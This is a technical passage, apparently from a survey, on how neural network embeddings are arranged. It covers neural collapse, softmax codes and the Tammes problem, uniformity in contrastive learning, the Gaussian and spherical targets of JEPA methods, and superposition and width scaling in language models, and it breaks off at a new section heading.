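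Class arrangements that use fewer dimensions lose less strength as they pass through the layers. Suppose each of the L + 1 matrices (the embeddings and the L layers) has squared entries that sum to 1. If a matrix spreads this total evenly over r directions, it multiplies a vector along any of them by 1/√r, and this shrinkage compounds with each matrix. Ten classes need nine directions if arranged as a simplex, but only five if arranged as five opposite pairs. With one layer, the simplex has a margin of 0.111 and the pairs 0.100. With three layers, the margins are 0.012 and 0.020, so the pairs have the larger margin even though their angles are less evenly spread. Garrod and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many layers, the best arrangement within a family of symmetric solutions is a regular polygon in a plane.

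Width counteracts this effect. In a very wide network with small random starting weights, the scores first move towards the simplex pattern and often stay near it as training continues. Garrod and colleagues tested both effects by adding ReLU layers to ResNet-20 classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding more layers reduced the number of dimensions the scores effectively used, especially on MNIST, and making the added layers wider generally reversed this. So although the simplex is the best packing of directions, whether training reaches it also depends on how the network produces the vectors' lengths.

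### More classes than a simplex can hold

When n exceeds d + 1, no simplex fits, and the loss can no longer reach the limit derived above. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) worked out what replaces the simplex when all vectors have unit length and the temperature is very low.

At low temperature, the smallest margin dominates the loss, so minimising the loss means making that margin as large as possible. For given class vectors, the best embedding for class k is the unit vector h that maximises the smallest value of ⟨w_k − w_j, h⟩ over all other classes j. That maximum equals the distance from w_k to the convex hull of the other class vectors, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. Jiang and colleagues call an arrangement of class vectors a softmax code if it maximises the smallest of these n distances, and they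 prove that every optimal set of class vectors is a softmax code.

The Tammes problem instead maximises the smallest distance between two individual vectors. The two distances can differ considerably. If a class vector in a plane has a neighbour 30 degrees away on each side, it is 0.52 from either neighbour but only 0.13 from the line between them. The distance to the hull is the relevant one because an embedding has to score higher for its own class than for all the others at once.

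Despite this difference, the two problems have the same solutions wherever both have been solved in general. In a plane, the solution is a regular polygon, and for n up to d + 1 it is the simplex. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that the solutions always agree. If neither problem's solutions contain rattlers (here, classes with more than the minimum separation), then self-duality, where every optimal embedding equals its class vector, holds if and only if the two problems have the same solutions.

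### The range from d + 2 to 2d

Alcala and colleagues proved in 2026 that for the next range, n from d + 2 to 2d, softmax codes are exactly the Tammes solutions. By Rankin's theorem, the largest overlap in these solutions is 0.

One direction of the proof is short. If no other class vector has a positive overlap with w_k, then all the others, and therefore their hull, lie on or beyond the plane through the centre perpendicular to w_k. The hull is then at least 1 away from w_k. Jiang and colleagues had already shown that the smallest hull distance cannot exceed 1 in this range, so any arrangement that meets this condition for every class is optimal.

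The proof in the other direction uses Radon's theorem, which states that any d + 2 or more points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose hulls share a point. Suppose the shared point is the centre of the sphere. The hull of the group that doesn't include w_k then contains the centre. If some w_j makes an angle θ of less than 90 degrees with w_k, the hull of the vectors other than w_k contains the line segment from the centre to w_j, and w_k is sin θ from that segment, which is less than 1. If the shared point is elsewhere, Alcala and colleagues show that some class vector is again less than 1 from the hull of the others. A positive overlap therefore rules out a softmax code. Alcala and colleagues also show that none of these codes has a rattler, so every optimal embedding equals its class vector.

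Several arrangements in this range pack equally well, but the temperature determines which has the lowest cross-entropy. Alcala and colleagues compared all softmax codes at temperatures above zero, with each embedding equal to its class vector. Those with the lowest cross-entropy consist of n − d simplices in mutually perpendicular subspaces that together span the space. At low enough temperatures, one simplex is as large as possible and the rest are pairs of opposite vectors, while at high enough temperatures the simplices are as equal in size as possible.

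For six classes in four dimensions, the softmax codes are either a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite points, or two triangles. By the paper's formula, the tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss below a temperature of about 0.5, and the triangles do above it. Near that temperature the difference is small, so other influences on training could easily outweigh it. The proof compares only softmax codes, so at positive temperatures some other arrangement might have a lower loss.

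### Tests with up to 10,000 classes

Jiang and colleagues tested their predictions on three architectures, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and ResNeXt50. They reduced the embeddings to ten dimensions for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), and used 512 dimensions for a face-recognition dataset with 10,000 people. They normalized embeddings and class vectors to unit length and set the temperature to 0.1 for the first two datasets and 0.02 for the faces. In all cases, variation within classes fell towards zero, class vectors aligned with class means, and the smallest hull distance approached the best value found by numerical search.

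The tests in ten dimensions are more informative because training must spread the class vectors much more widely than random directions to approach the best hull distance. The 240-point arrangement in eight dimensions shows that 100 or 200 vectors can all be at least 60 degrees apart in ten dimensions, while the closest two of 100 random directions there are typically less than 30 degrees apart.

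Random directions would already separate the 10,000 faces well. The largest overlap between any two would typically be about 0.25. The distance from a class vector to the hull of the others is at least 1 minus its largest overlap, so every hull distance would be about 0.75 or more. With this many classes, no arrangement can bring every hull distance to 1. Even so, the smallest hull distance at the end of training increased as the temperature fell.

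The match also depends on the unit-length constraint. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two-dimensional embeddings on 30 classes, using ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights) instead of the constraint. The class means had unequal lengths and were unevenly spaced even after scaling to unit length. The same happened in the unconstrained features model with a penalty on length. That model can place its features freely, so the uneven spacing was not caused by limits on where the real network can place its embeddings. With the constraint, the classes were evenly spaced around the circle.

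Even a perfect softmax code does not determine which class takes which position. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with two-dimensional embeddings on images of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The four class vectors formed a square, and in all five runs cats and dogs were neighbours. When they fixed the vectors in advance with cats and dogs at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the two other arrangements. With six classes, separating similar animals and vehicles in this way lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. All these arrangements are equally good packings, so packing theory predicts the positions but not which assignments of classes to them work better on new images.

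### Unequal classes and incomplete training

The Tammes problem gives every point equal weight, but when classes differ in size, the loss gives more weight to those with more examples. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) reviews earlier work on this case, including that of Cong Fang and colleagues, who discovered minority collapse in 2021. Fang's team analysed a version of the unconstrained features model with two equally large groups of classes, one with many examples per class and one with few. When the imbalance is severe enough, the vectors of the rare classes merge into a single direction. Separating them would reduce the loss on only a few examples and would use vector length that improves the scores of common classes.

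The merged classes have an overlap of 1, the worst possible packing, even when the space has enough dimensions for a simplex. The training objective causes this bad spacing, and fixing the class vectors in advance can prevent it. Wu and Papyan cite a result that neural collapse still occurs in this model with classes of unequal size if the class vectors are fixed as a simplex.

Stopping training early also leaves the geometry incomplete. Wu and Papyan cite a study of small ResNets that had not yet converged, in which variation within classes fell and levelled off before the other measures of collapse did. A network can therefore have compact classes whose means are not yet evenly spaced.

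### Language models as classifiers of tokens

A language model, seen as a classifier with one class per token, violates all the usual conditions for neural collapse. There are far more classes than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and training usually stops after a few passes through the data. The preceding text also often leaves the correct class uncertain. In TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, more than half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only about three quarters of these.

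Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on TinyStories, with 64 to 1,024 dimensions and 29,233 tokens in use. They treated each token as a class and computed its class mean by averaging the last-layer embeddings of the contexts it followed. Larger and longer-trained models had less measured variation within classes, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest class mean. But the class means did not align with the token vectors, and the cosines between class means did not become more equal. The logarithmic energy of the class means, an average repulsion between pairs, improved with scale.

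This suggests that the means spread out, but not that they approach an optimal packing. These models have 29 to 457 tokens per dimension, and at those ratios a very good arrangement and a random one give almost the same average over all pairs.

The apparent collapse within classes has a similar problem. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within two classes by the fourth power of the distance between their means, so doubling the length of every vector is enough to cut the measure to a quarter of its value. They also found that class means grow longer with width and training, which could explain part of the trend. Abrahao reports that a measure of the same kind produced a spurious trend with model size in an earlier version of his work.

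Abrahao instead measured shares of the total variance, which do not change when the vectors are rescaled, in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. He grouped hidden states from a late layer by the next token, and grouped those tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was among contexts followed by the same token. Differences between tokens within a category accounted for 4–13%, and differences between categories for 4–12%. In GPT-2 XL, the exception, the within-token share was 69%, but the category means were nearly collinear. There was no consistent trend with model size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

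Further training cannot remove this variation without making the predictions worse, because two contexts may be followed by the same token but make different alternatives likely. A model that gave them identical embeddings would have to predict the same probabilities for both. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves a lower limit on the variation in embeddings within a category, which rises with how much information the context gives about which of the two comes next.

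The spacing of the class means may be related to how well a model predicts. Wu and Papyan trained the same two-layer model 21 times, changing only the order of the training data. Across these runs, how evenly the class means were spread accounted for 49% of the variance in validation loss, while how equal they were in length accounted for only 3%. The model was small and made a single pass through the data in each run. The correlation also does not show whether better spacing improves prediction or the two merely improve together.

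## Embeddings trained to be uniform on the sphere

A classifier places one vector for each class. Without labels, training can treat each input as its own class and spread out the embeddings of the inputs. Contrastive learning does this by making two views of each input, such as two random crops of a photograph, and training the network to pull their embeddings together and push the embeddings of other inputs away. Most contrastive methods scale embeddings to unit length, so training spreads them over a sphere.

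### Alignment and uniformity

Let u and v be the embeddings of two views of one input, called a positive pair, and let u₁, …, u_m be the embeddings of m other inputs, called negatives. The usual loss is

−log [ e^(⟨u, v⟩/τ) / (e^(⟨u, v⟩/τ) + Σᵢ e^(⟨uᵢ, v⟩/τ)) ]

This is the cross-entropy for picking out u as the partner of v among m + 1 candidates, and τ is again the temperature.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that this loss splits into two parts when there are many negatives. The logarithm of the quotient is a difference, so the loss equals

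−⟨u, v⟩/τ + log(e^(⟨u, v⟩/τ) + Σᵢ e^(⟨uᵢ, v⟩/τ))

Subtracting the constant log m divides everything inside the logarithm by m. As m grows, the positive pair's share of the sum vanishes, and the rest approaches an average over all inputs. The mean loss therefore approaches

−(1/τ) E⟨u, v⟩ + E log E′ e^(⟨u′, v⟩/τ)

Here E averages over positive pairs and E′ over an independent input with embedding u′. The first term measures alignment and is lowest when both views of every input have the same embedding. The second measures uniformity, and Wang and Isola proved that the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises it if the network can produce that distribution. They also proved that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

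At low temperatures, the limit can describe training poorly. MoCo, a widely used contrastive method, has used 65,536 negatives. With τ = 0.07, a perfectly aligned pair contributes e^(1/0.07)/65,536, or about 24, to the expression inside the logarithm, while uniformly spread negatives in 128 dimensions contribute only about 2.2. The limit drops the larger term. With τ = 0.5, the dropped term is about 0.0001, which is negligible.

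### Why the uniform distribution is the minimiser

To measure the two properties separately, Wang and Isola use the mean squared distance between positive pairs for alignment. For uniformity, they use the logarithm of the mean Gaussian energy between independent inputs:

U = log E e^(−t|u − v|²)

Here u and v belong to two different inputs, and t is a positive constant, often 2. Lower values are better. Because |u − v|² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩, setting t = 1/(2τ) gives the same exponential as in the contrastive loss, up to a constant factor. The only other change is that the logarithm is outside both averages.

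Minimising a simpler measure, such as the average overlap, would not ensure uniformity. Any distribution with mean zero minimises the average overlap, including one that puts half the embeddings at one point and half at the opposite point.

The Gaussian energy also depends on higher powers of the overlap. We can expand e^(2t⟨u, v⟩) as a series in powers of ⟨u, v⟩, and every coefficient is positive. The average of ⟨u, v⟩ᵖ is the squared length of the mean of the vector that lists all products of p coordinates of u. The energy of the difference between two distributions is therefore a sum of squares. It is zero only if the two distributions have the same averages for all such products, which means that they are the same distribution.

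Any distribution on the sphere can be written as the uniform distribution plus a deviation. Its energy is the energy of the uniform distribution, plus twice the interaction between the two parts, plus the energy of the deviation. The interaction is zero because a point has the same interaction energy with the uniform distribution wherever it sits on the sphere, and the deviation adds as much mass as it removes. The energy of the deviation is positive unless the deviation is zero, so the uniform distribution is the only minimiser.

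Independent random directions are uniformly distributed on the sphere, but the individual points are not evenly spaced. A network that reached perfect uniformity would therefore produce embeddings whose overlaps match the random baseline. For a very large set of inputs, the loss gives no reason to expect better spacing than this.

### Finite batches and datasets

A small set of points can be arranged to have a lower U than a random sample. For n ≤ d + 1 points, the simplex is universally optimal, so it has the lowest Gaussian energy. If we average over distinct pairs, its U is −2t · n/(n − 1). For 128 points in 128 dimensions and t = 2, that is −4.03, compared with −3.94 for random points.

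A network can't arrange every batch as a simplex, however, because batches are drawn at random and any two inputs can land in the same one. Averaged over batches, the energy between distinct inputs equals the average over all pairs in the dataset. Minimizing it therefore means spreading out the whole dataset, which usually has far more than d + 1 points. Wang and Isola prove that the lowest-energy arrangements approach the uniform distribution as the number of points grows.

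The two goals also conflict when the dataset is finite. If every view of an image has the same embedding, n images occupy only n points, and no finite set of points is perfectly uniform.

### Do the two measures predict accuracy?

Wang and Isola trained several hundred networks on images and text, varying the loss, the temperature, the batch size and the number of dimensions. Networks with low values on both measures generally performed best on later tasks. They also trained networks on the two measures instead of the contrastive loss. The table compares the best network of each kind.

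| Task | Contrastive loss | Two measures only |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, ten image classes | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, 100 image classes | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, the two measures did only about 0.2 percentage points better than the contrastive loss. They did three to four points worse on both text tasks, so they do not capture everything useful in the contrastive loss.

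Another experiment gives better evidence that alignment and uniformity affect accuracy. Wang and Isola took a network trained at a poor temperature, 2.5, and trained it further to improve alignment, uniformity, or both. Improving both raised accuracy steadily, but improving only one worsened the other and lowered accuracy. In separate runs that weighted alignment far more than uniformity, all embeddings collapsed to a single point.

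### Temperature and the cost of uniformity

The contrastive loss pushes a negative uᵢ away from v with a strength proportional to e^(⟨uᵢ, v⟩/τ). If two negatives have overlaps of 0.8 and 0.2 with v, the push on the closer one is 3.3 times as strong at a temperature of 0.5 and more than 5,000 times as strong at 0.07. Low temperatures concentrate the repulsion on the nearest negatives. At very high temperatures, the loss pushes all negatives about equally, which moves the mean embedding towards zero but does little else to spread the points.

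The nearest negatives are often inputs that ought to be close, such as another photograph of the same breed of dog. Lowering the temperature makes embeddings more uniform but reduces their tolerance, the mean overlap between inputs of the same class. Feng Wang and Huaping Liu called this the uniformity–tolerance dilemma in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2021). An intermediate temperature therefore tends to work best. The best purely contrastive networks in Wang and Isola's experiments had temperatures between 0.05 and 0.19.

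The conflict is severe in high dimensions. Suppose the embeddings are perfectly uniform and one class contains 0.1% of all inputs. The mean overlap within the class is the squared length of its mean embedding, which is largest when the class fills a round cap covering 0.1% of the sphere. Even then, the mean overlap is only about 0.09 in 128 dimensions and about 0.006 in 2,048. Perfect uniformity therefore rules out tight clusters, but classification can still be accurate because a plane can separate the cap from the rest of the sphere.

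### Embeddings that use only some dimensions

The Gaussian measure changes little when embeddings leave many dimensions unused. Wang and Isola give its lowest possible value in d dimensions as −2t + log ₀F₁(d/2; t²), where ₀F₁(a; z) is the series 1 + z/a + z²/(2a(a + 1)) + …. The same formula applies to embeddings that are uniform within a smaller subspace, with d set to the subspace's dimension, because the distances between them don't depend on the unused dimensions. With t = 2, embeddings spread uniformly over 128 dimensions score −3.94, and embeddings confined to half of those dimensions score −3.88. This difference is easy to detect in a large batch, but it is less than 2% of the measure's range, so training can lower the measure only slightly by using the remaining dimensions.

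*Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that a measure of uniformity should meet. Reordering the embeddings, rescaling them or duplicating the whole set should not change the result. Adding dimensions that carry no new information, either zeros or copies of the existing coordinates, should make it worse. The Gaussian measure fails the conditions about added dimensions because neither change alters the distances between embeddings of unit length. If it is averaged over distinct pairs, it also fails the duplication condition, since every point then has a copy at distance zero.

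Their alternative uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into another. Let μ be the mean of the embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix. The measure compares a Gaussian with this mean and covariance to one with mean zero and covariance I/d, which resembles the uniform distribution on the sphere in high dimensions:

W² = |μ|² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√d) tr Σ^(1/2)

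The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For unit vectors, |μ|² + tr Σ = 1. If the embeddings are uniform on the sphere in r of the d dimensions, the formula becomes W² = 2 − 2√(r/d). The table compares the two measures for d = 128.

| Dimensions used | Gaussian measure, t = 2 | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.94 | 0 |
| 64 | −3.88 | 0.77 |
| 32 | −3.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −3.08 | 1.22 |
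| None (all embeddings coincide) | 0 | 1.41 |

The Wasserstein measure is highly sensitive to lost dimensions, but it depends only on the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Like the mean squared overlap, it can therefore be optimal even when many embeddings coincide, for example when the same number sit at each end of every axis.

### Minimum energy as a penalty on weights

Repulsion can also act on a network's weights. To stop neurons from duplicating one another, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, scaled each layer's neuron weight vectors to unit length and added their Riesz energy to the training loss. In a second version, each vector also repels the negatives of the others, which treats the vectors as lines through the origin. They reported better results in image classification and face recognition.

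These gains probably do not come from improving on random spacing. For 64 neurons with 576 weights each, and an energy of 1 divided by the squared distance, random weight vectors have an average energy of about 0.501 per pair. The minimum, reached by a simplex, is 0.492, so an ordinary random initialization is already within 2% of it. The penalty can have a larger effect if training later draws the weight vectors together.

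### A Gaussian target

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also train a network to predict the embedding of one view from another, but they do not need negatives. Without some safeguard, such a network can give every input the same embedding. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposes to prevent this by using an isotropic Gaussian as the target for the whole distribution of embeddings. The coordinates of an isotropic Gaussian are independent normal variables with the same variance.

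Part of their argument concerns linear predictors fitted to the embeddings. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the embeddings along their principal directions. In ordinary least squares, random errors in the labels give the fitted coefficients a total variance proportional to Σ 1/λᵢ. If the total of the λᵢ is fixed, this sum is lowest when they are all equal. For example, the sum is 2.67 for two directions with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, but 2 if both variances are 1. If the fit includes a penalty on large coefficients, unequal variances also increase the bias for at least one possible task.

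This argument requires equal variances, which both the isotropic Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a sphere have. The case for the Gaussian in particular rests on a theorem about nearest-neighbour prediction. This method averages the labels of all embeddings within a fixed radius of a point. If the embeddings are denser on one side of the point, that side contributes more labels and biases the average. The main part of the bias depends on how steeply the density changes. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, among sufficiently smooth densities with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this part of the bias. The theorem covers densities that fill the whole space, so it does not compare the Gaussian with distributions on a sphere.

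Balestriero and LeCun introduced SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization) to reach this target. At each training step, it projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions, typically about a thousand. It compares the distribution of each projection with a standard normal curve and penalises the difference. If the projections matched the normal curve in every direction, the embeddings would have the target distribution.

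A large LeJEPA network reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier. Across eight other image datasets, a LeJEPA network with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5%. I-JEPA, an earlier method, averaged 78.5% with 632 million parameters and three times as many passes through the data, and an improved version of I-JEPA reached 80.7%. These comparisons show that LeJEPA is competitive, but they do not isolate the effect of the Gaussian shape, because the networks differ in many other ways.

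### A spherical target

In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to distributions on curved surfaces and found a different optimum. They consider the worst case over a class of tasks whose answers vary smoothly with the embedding. On any closed surface, such as a sphere or a torus (a ring's surface), the uniform distribution gives the lowest nearest-neighbour bias. For a smooth density that is positive everywhere in ordinary space, such as a Gaussian, the main term of the worst-case bias grows without limit as the number of examples increases and the class of tasks expands with it.

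Many surfaces have a uniform distribution, so this result does not single out the sphere. Nicollier and colleagues therefore also consider kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear predictor that weights examples by similarity. When similarity is measured by e^(κ⟨x, y⟩) for a positive constant κ, the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises the worst-case bias. This distribution is also optimal for linear prediction, so it is optimal for all three predictors under their assumptions.

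One training method scales embeddings to unit length and trains their random projections to match the random baseline, which is the distribution of overlaps between random directions.

The Gaussian and spherical targets have the same distribution of directions, because the direction of an isotropic Gaussian vector is exactly uniform on the sphere. They differ mostly in length, which is fixed on the sphere but varies slightly for a Gaussian. In 256 dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector has a length of about 16, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

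It is not surprising, then, that neither target wins consistently. The table gives the results of both methods in experiments by Nicollier and colleagues.

| Test | LeJEPA | SPHERE-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18, nearest neighbours | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet-100, small transformer, nearest neighbours | 67.4% | 69.0% |
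| Galaxy images, nearest neighbours | 70.6% | 68.7% |
| Retrieval of matching textures | 85.5% | 91.8% |

The theory predicts that the sphere does better in nearest-neighbour prediction, but in the experiments it does better in some cases and worse in others. The ImageNet figures come from a single run of each method, while the ImageNet-100 and galaxy figures are averages over four runs. The largest gain is in texture retrieval, a task that Nicollier and colleagues designed to test nearest neighbours.

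Neither theorem applies directly to most of these scores. Both methods shape the output of the projection head, a small extra network that researchers usually discard before testing. The classifiers and nearest-neighbour tests use the layer before it, whose embeddings need not have the target distribution.

### A target that matches the data

*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) studies which target distribution lets a network recover the variables that generated its inputs, rather than which is best for unknown tasks. The data have a known hidden state, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, but the network receives only images. Each positive pair shows the state before and after a small random movement. The network is trained to keep the two embeddings close while matching the overall distribution of embeddings to the target.

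Earlier in 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero showed that if the hidden variables fill ordinary space and the movements add independent noise to each variable, the Gaussian is the only distribution that guarantees recovery of the variables up to a linear map. Nicollier and colleagues prove that other distributions also guarantee this when the hidden state lies on a curved surface. If the state is uniform on a sphere and the target is the same sphere, every optimal network recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection.

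Recovery works because nonlinear functions of the hidden variables change more between the two views than the variables themselves do. Suppose each hidden variable is Gaussian and has a correlation of 0.95 between the views. Scaled to unit variance, the variable has a mean squared change of 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.10. Its square has a correlation of 0.95², so at the same variance its mean squared change is 0.195. The target distribution fixes the variance of the embeddings, so the network minimises their change by using the variables themselves. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the gap is larger, because the correlation for quadratic functions is 0.95³ and their change is 0.285. In 128 dimensions, the sphere has almost no advantage over the Gaussian.

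The theorem assumes that the observations preserve all information about the state, that positive pairs follow a particular random process, and that the embeddings match the target exactly. Nicollier and colleagues tested it on images of a robot that moves in a plane (with a Gaussian hidden state), a rabbit figure seen from different directions (spherical), and an arm with two joints (toroidal). The table shows how much of the variance in the hidden state a linear map could recover from the embeddings.

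| Hidden state | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Toroidal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The matching target gave the best recovery in every row, but the 0.996 for the torus averages only the five runs out of ten that succeeded. The other five averaged about 0.6, apparently because training got stuck in poor local minima.

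The advantage persisted in higher dimensions. When the hidden state lay on a product of two spheres with 128 dimensions in total, the matching target recovered 97% of the variance, while the better of two Gaussian targets recovered 79%. Choosing a target means assuming something about the data, and the hidden geometry of photographs or text is unknown. Nicollier and colleagues do not claim that any target is best for all data.

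### Direction and length

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, question whether LeJEPA reaches its Gaussian target and whether it should. They generated batches of 256 embeddings confined to part of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Used as a statistical test, SIGReg accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32.

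Random projections have trouble detecting the missing dimensions because of sampling noise. If embeddings use 48 of 64 dimensions, the variance of a projection differs from one direction to another by about 0.10. With 256 embeddings, each variance estimate has a sampling error of about 0.09. Larger batches reduce this noise, but using more directions does not.

Pairwise overlaps show the problem much more clearly. By the Welch bound, 256 unit vectors in 32 dimensions have a mean squared overlap of at least 0.027, while random vectors in 64 dimensions average 0.0156, with a variation of only about 0.0001 between batches. Das and Chaudhari use this difference in a new penalty that compares the full distribution of pairwise overlaps with the distribution for random directions. The penalty rejected all the collapsed batches that SIGReg had accepted.

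Their other objection is that the length of an embedding is not independent of its direction in trained networks, as it would be in an isotropic Gaussian. LeJEPA also penalises the distance between views of the same image. This distance grows with the length of the embeddings, so the penalty is lowest when images whose views disagree have short embeddings. In trained networks, ambiguous images did have shorter embeddings.

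Das and Chaudhari's method, PolarReg, keeps the Gaussian's distribution of lengths and its uniform distribution of directions, but lets length depend on direction. On ImageNet-100, an early version reached 81.0% accuracy without a penalty on this dependence and 80.0% with it, while SIGReg reached 78.9%. On ImageNet, the final version reached 77.2% after 100 passes through the data, and LeJEPA reached 75.6% with the same type of network. A classifier was right on 76.7% of all ImageNet test images, but on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

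However, high accuracy does not require uniform directions. In the same comparison, iBOT, an older method that does not prescribe a distribution for its embeddings, reached 79.8% on ImageNet, while PolarReg reached 76.7% with a network of the same size and the same number of passes through the data.

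## Token vectors and hidden states in language models

Contrastive training explicitly spreads embeddings apart, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token. Published measurements seem to conflict on whether its vectors still end up well spread. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the squared overlaps between token vectors fall roughly as 1/d, as they would for random directions. Other studies find that two unrelated vectors inside a language model often have a cosine above 0.9.

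This is partly because these studies measured different vectors. Liu and colleagues measured token vectors, which are the rows of the output matrix. The high cosines come mostly from hidden states, which are the activation vectors a layer produces when the model processes a particular text.

### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues adapted the ReLU toy model to make some features more common than others, as some words are in a language. Feature i was active with probability pᵢ, which decreased as the rank i increased, and each active feature had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. In most experiments, inputs had one active feature on average. The largest networks had 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

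Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay. With enough weight decay, the vectors of rare features shrink to almost nothing and the network stores roughly d features, which they call weak superposition. Negative weight decay pulls every vector towards length 1, and the network then stores all n features, which they call strong superposition.

In weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from features that the network does not store. If it outputs zero for feature i, the expected squared error is pᵢ times the mean squared strength, which is 4/3. The loss is therefore about

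L ≈ (4/3) Σ pᵢ over the features not stored

Suppose that pᵢ, the frequency of the i-th most common feature, is proportional to 1/i^α with α > 1, and that a network of width d stores only the d most common features. The sum of pᵢ over the remaining features is then roughly proportional to 1/d^(α−1), and so is the loss. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

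In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, which grows with the squared overlaps. For well-spread vectors with n much larger than d, the mean squared overlap is close to 1/d, so doubling the width should halve the loss. The trained networks behaved this way for three very different frequency distributions. Fitting the loss to a curve proportional to 1/d^a gave an exponent a of 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline.

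Common features were better spaced than rare ones, which had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The vectors of common features tended to be longer than 1. The number of vectors longer than 1 grew roughly as d²/2, close to the largest possible size of an equiangular tight frame, and their mean squared overlap was near the Welch limit. When all features had similar frequencies, the absolute overlaps among these vectors also varied less than those of random vectors, so they were closer to equiangular.

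When frequencies were very unequal, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/d, with an exponent near 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues suggest that rare features then dominate the loss. If about d²/2 features are well spaced, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to 1/d^(2(α−1)). This argument does not explain why the exponent stays near 1 for α between 1 and 1.5, where the rare features' share would fall more slowly than 1/d and so should eventually dominate. Liu and colleagues present the rule as an observation and have not solved the model.

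### The output matrices of four model families

Liu and colleagues compared language models with the toy model by treating each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as that feature's direction. They examined four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They classified all these models as being in strong superposition because none of the rows had a length near zero and there were far more tokens than dimensions.

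Liu and colleagues then scaled the rows to unit length and computed the overlap of every pair. They found that the mean squared overlaps roughly followed 1/d, but described the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

An approximation connects these overlaps to the training loss. Suppose that the last hidden state has length 1 and points exactly along the correct token's vector, and that all token vectors have length s. The correct token then scores s, and a token whose vector has overlap x with the correct one scores sx. The cross-entropy is

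log(1 + Σ e^(−s(1−x))) over all other tokens

For a small overlap x, e^(sx) is about 1 + sx + s²x²/2. Liu and colleagues argue that the linear terms depend mainly on the language, because words that can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", have similar vectors. The squared terms then account for most of the effect of width.

The starting assumption is strong. In the small language models that Wu and Papyan trained, the average hidden state before a token did not align with that token's vector.

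Liu and colleagues also measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/d^a + constant

The fit used the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind, the exponent derived from the published relation between loss and number of parameters was 0.88 ± 0.06.

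### Random vectors follow the same law

Random vectors also follow the 1/d law, so the law does not show that the token vectors are optimally packed. With 50,000 tokens, the mean squared overlap of random vectors is 2% above the Welch limit in 1,024 dimensions and 20% above it in 8,192. Over that range, the random value falls by a factor of 8 and the Welch limit by a factor of 9.4. This difference is hard to detect in noisy data from models with different vocabularies.

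Token vectors can follow the 1/d law even when they are poorly spread. If every model confined its token vectors to half of its d dimensions, the mean squared overlap would be about 2/d, which also halves when the width doubles. Scaling as 1/d therefore shows only that the number of dimensions a model effectively uses grows in proportion to its width.

The spread of the individual overlaps would be a better test of packing, because it is zero in an equiangular tight frame. Liu and colleagues report how this spread compares with that of random vectors for the toy model, but not for the language models.

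The loss exponent is also ambiguous because wider models in all four families generally have more layers and many more parameters, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the loss due to limited depth to be of similar size. They also mention an earlier theory in which loss falls as 1/d for a different reason, because a wider network averages the errors of more parts doing the same task. They think that theory applies mainly to networks that have more parameters than they need.

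### Later work on width and loss

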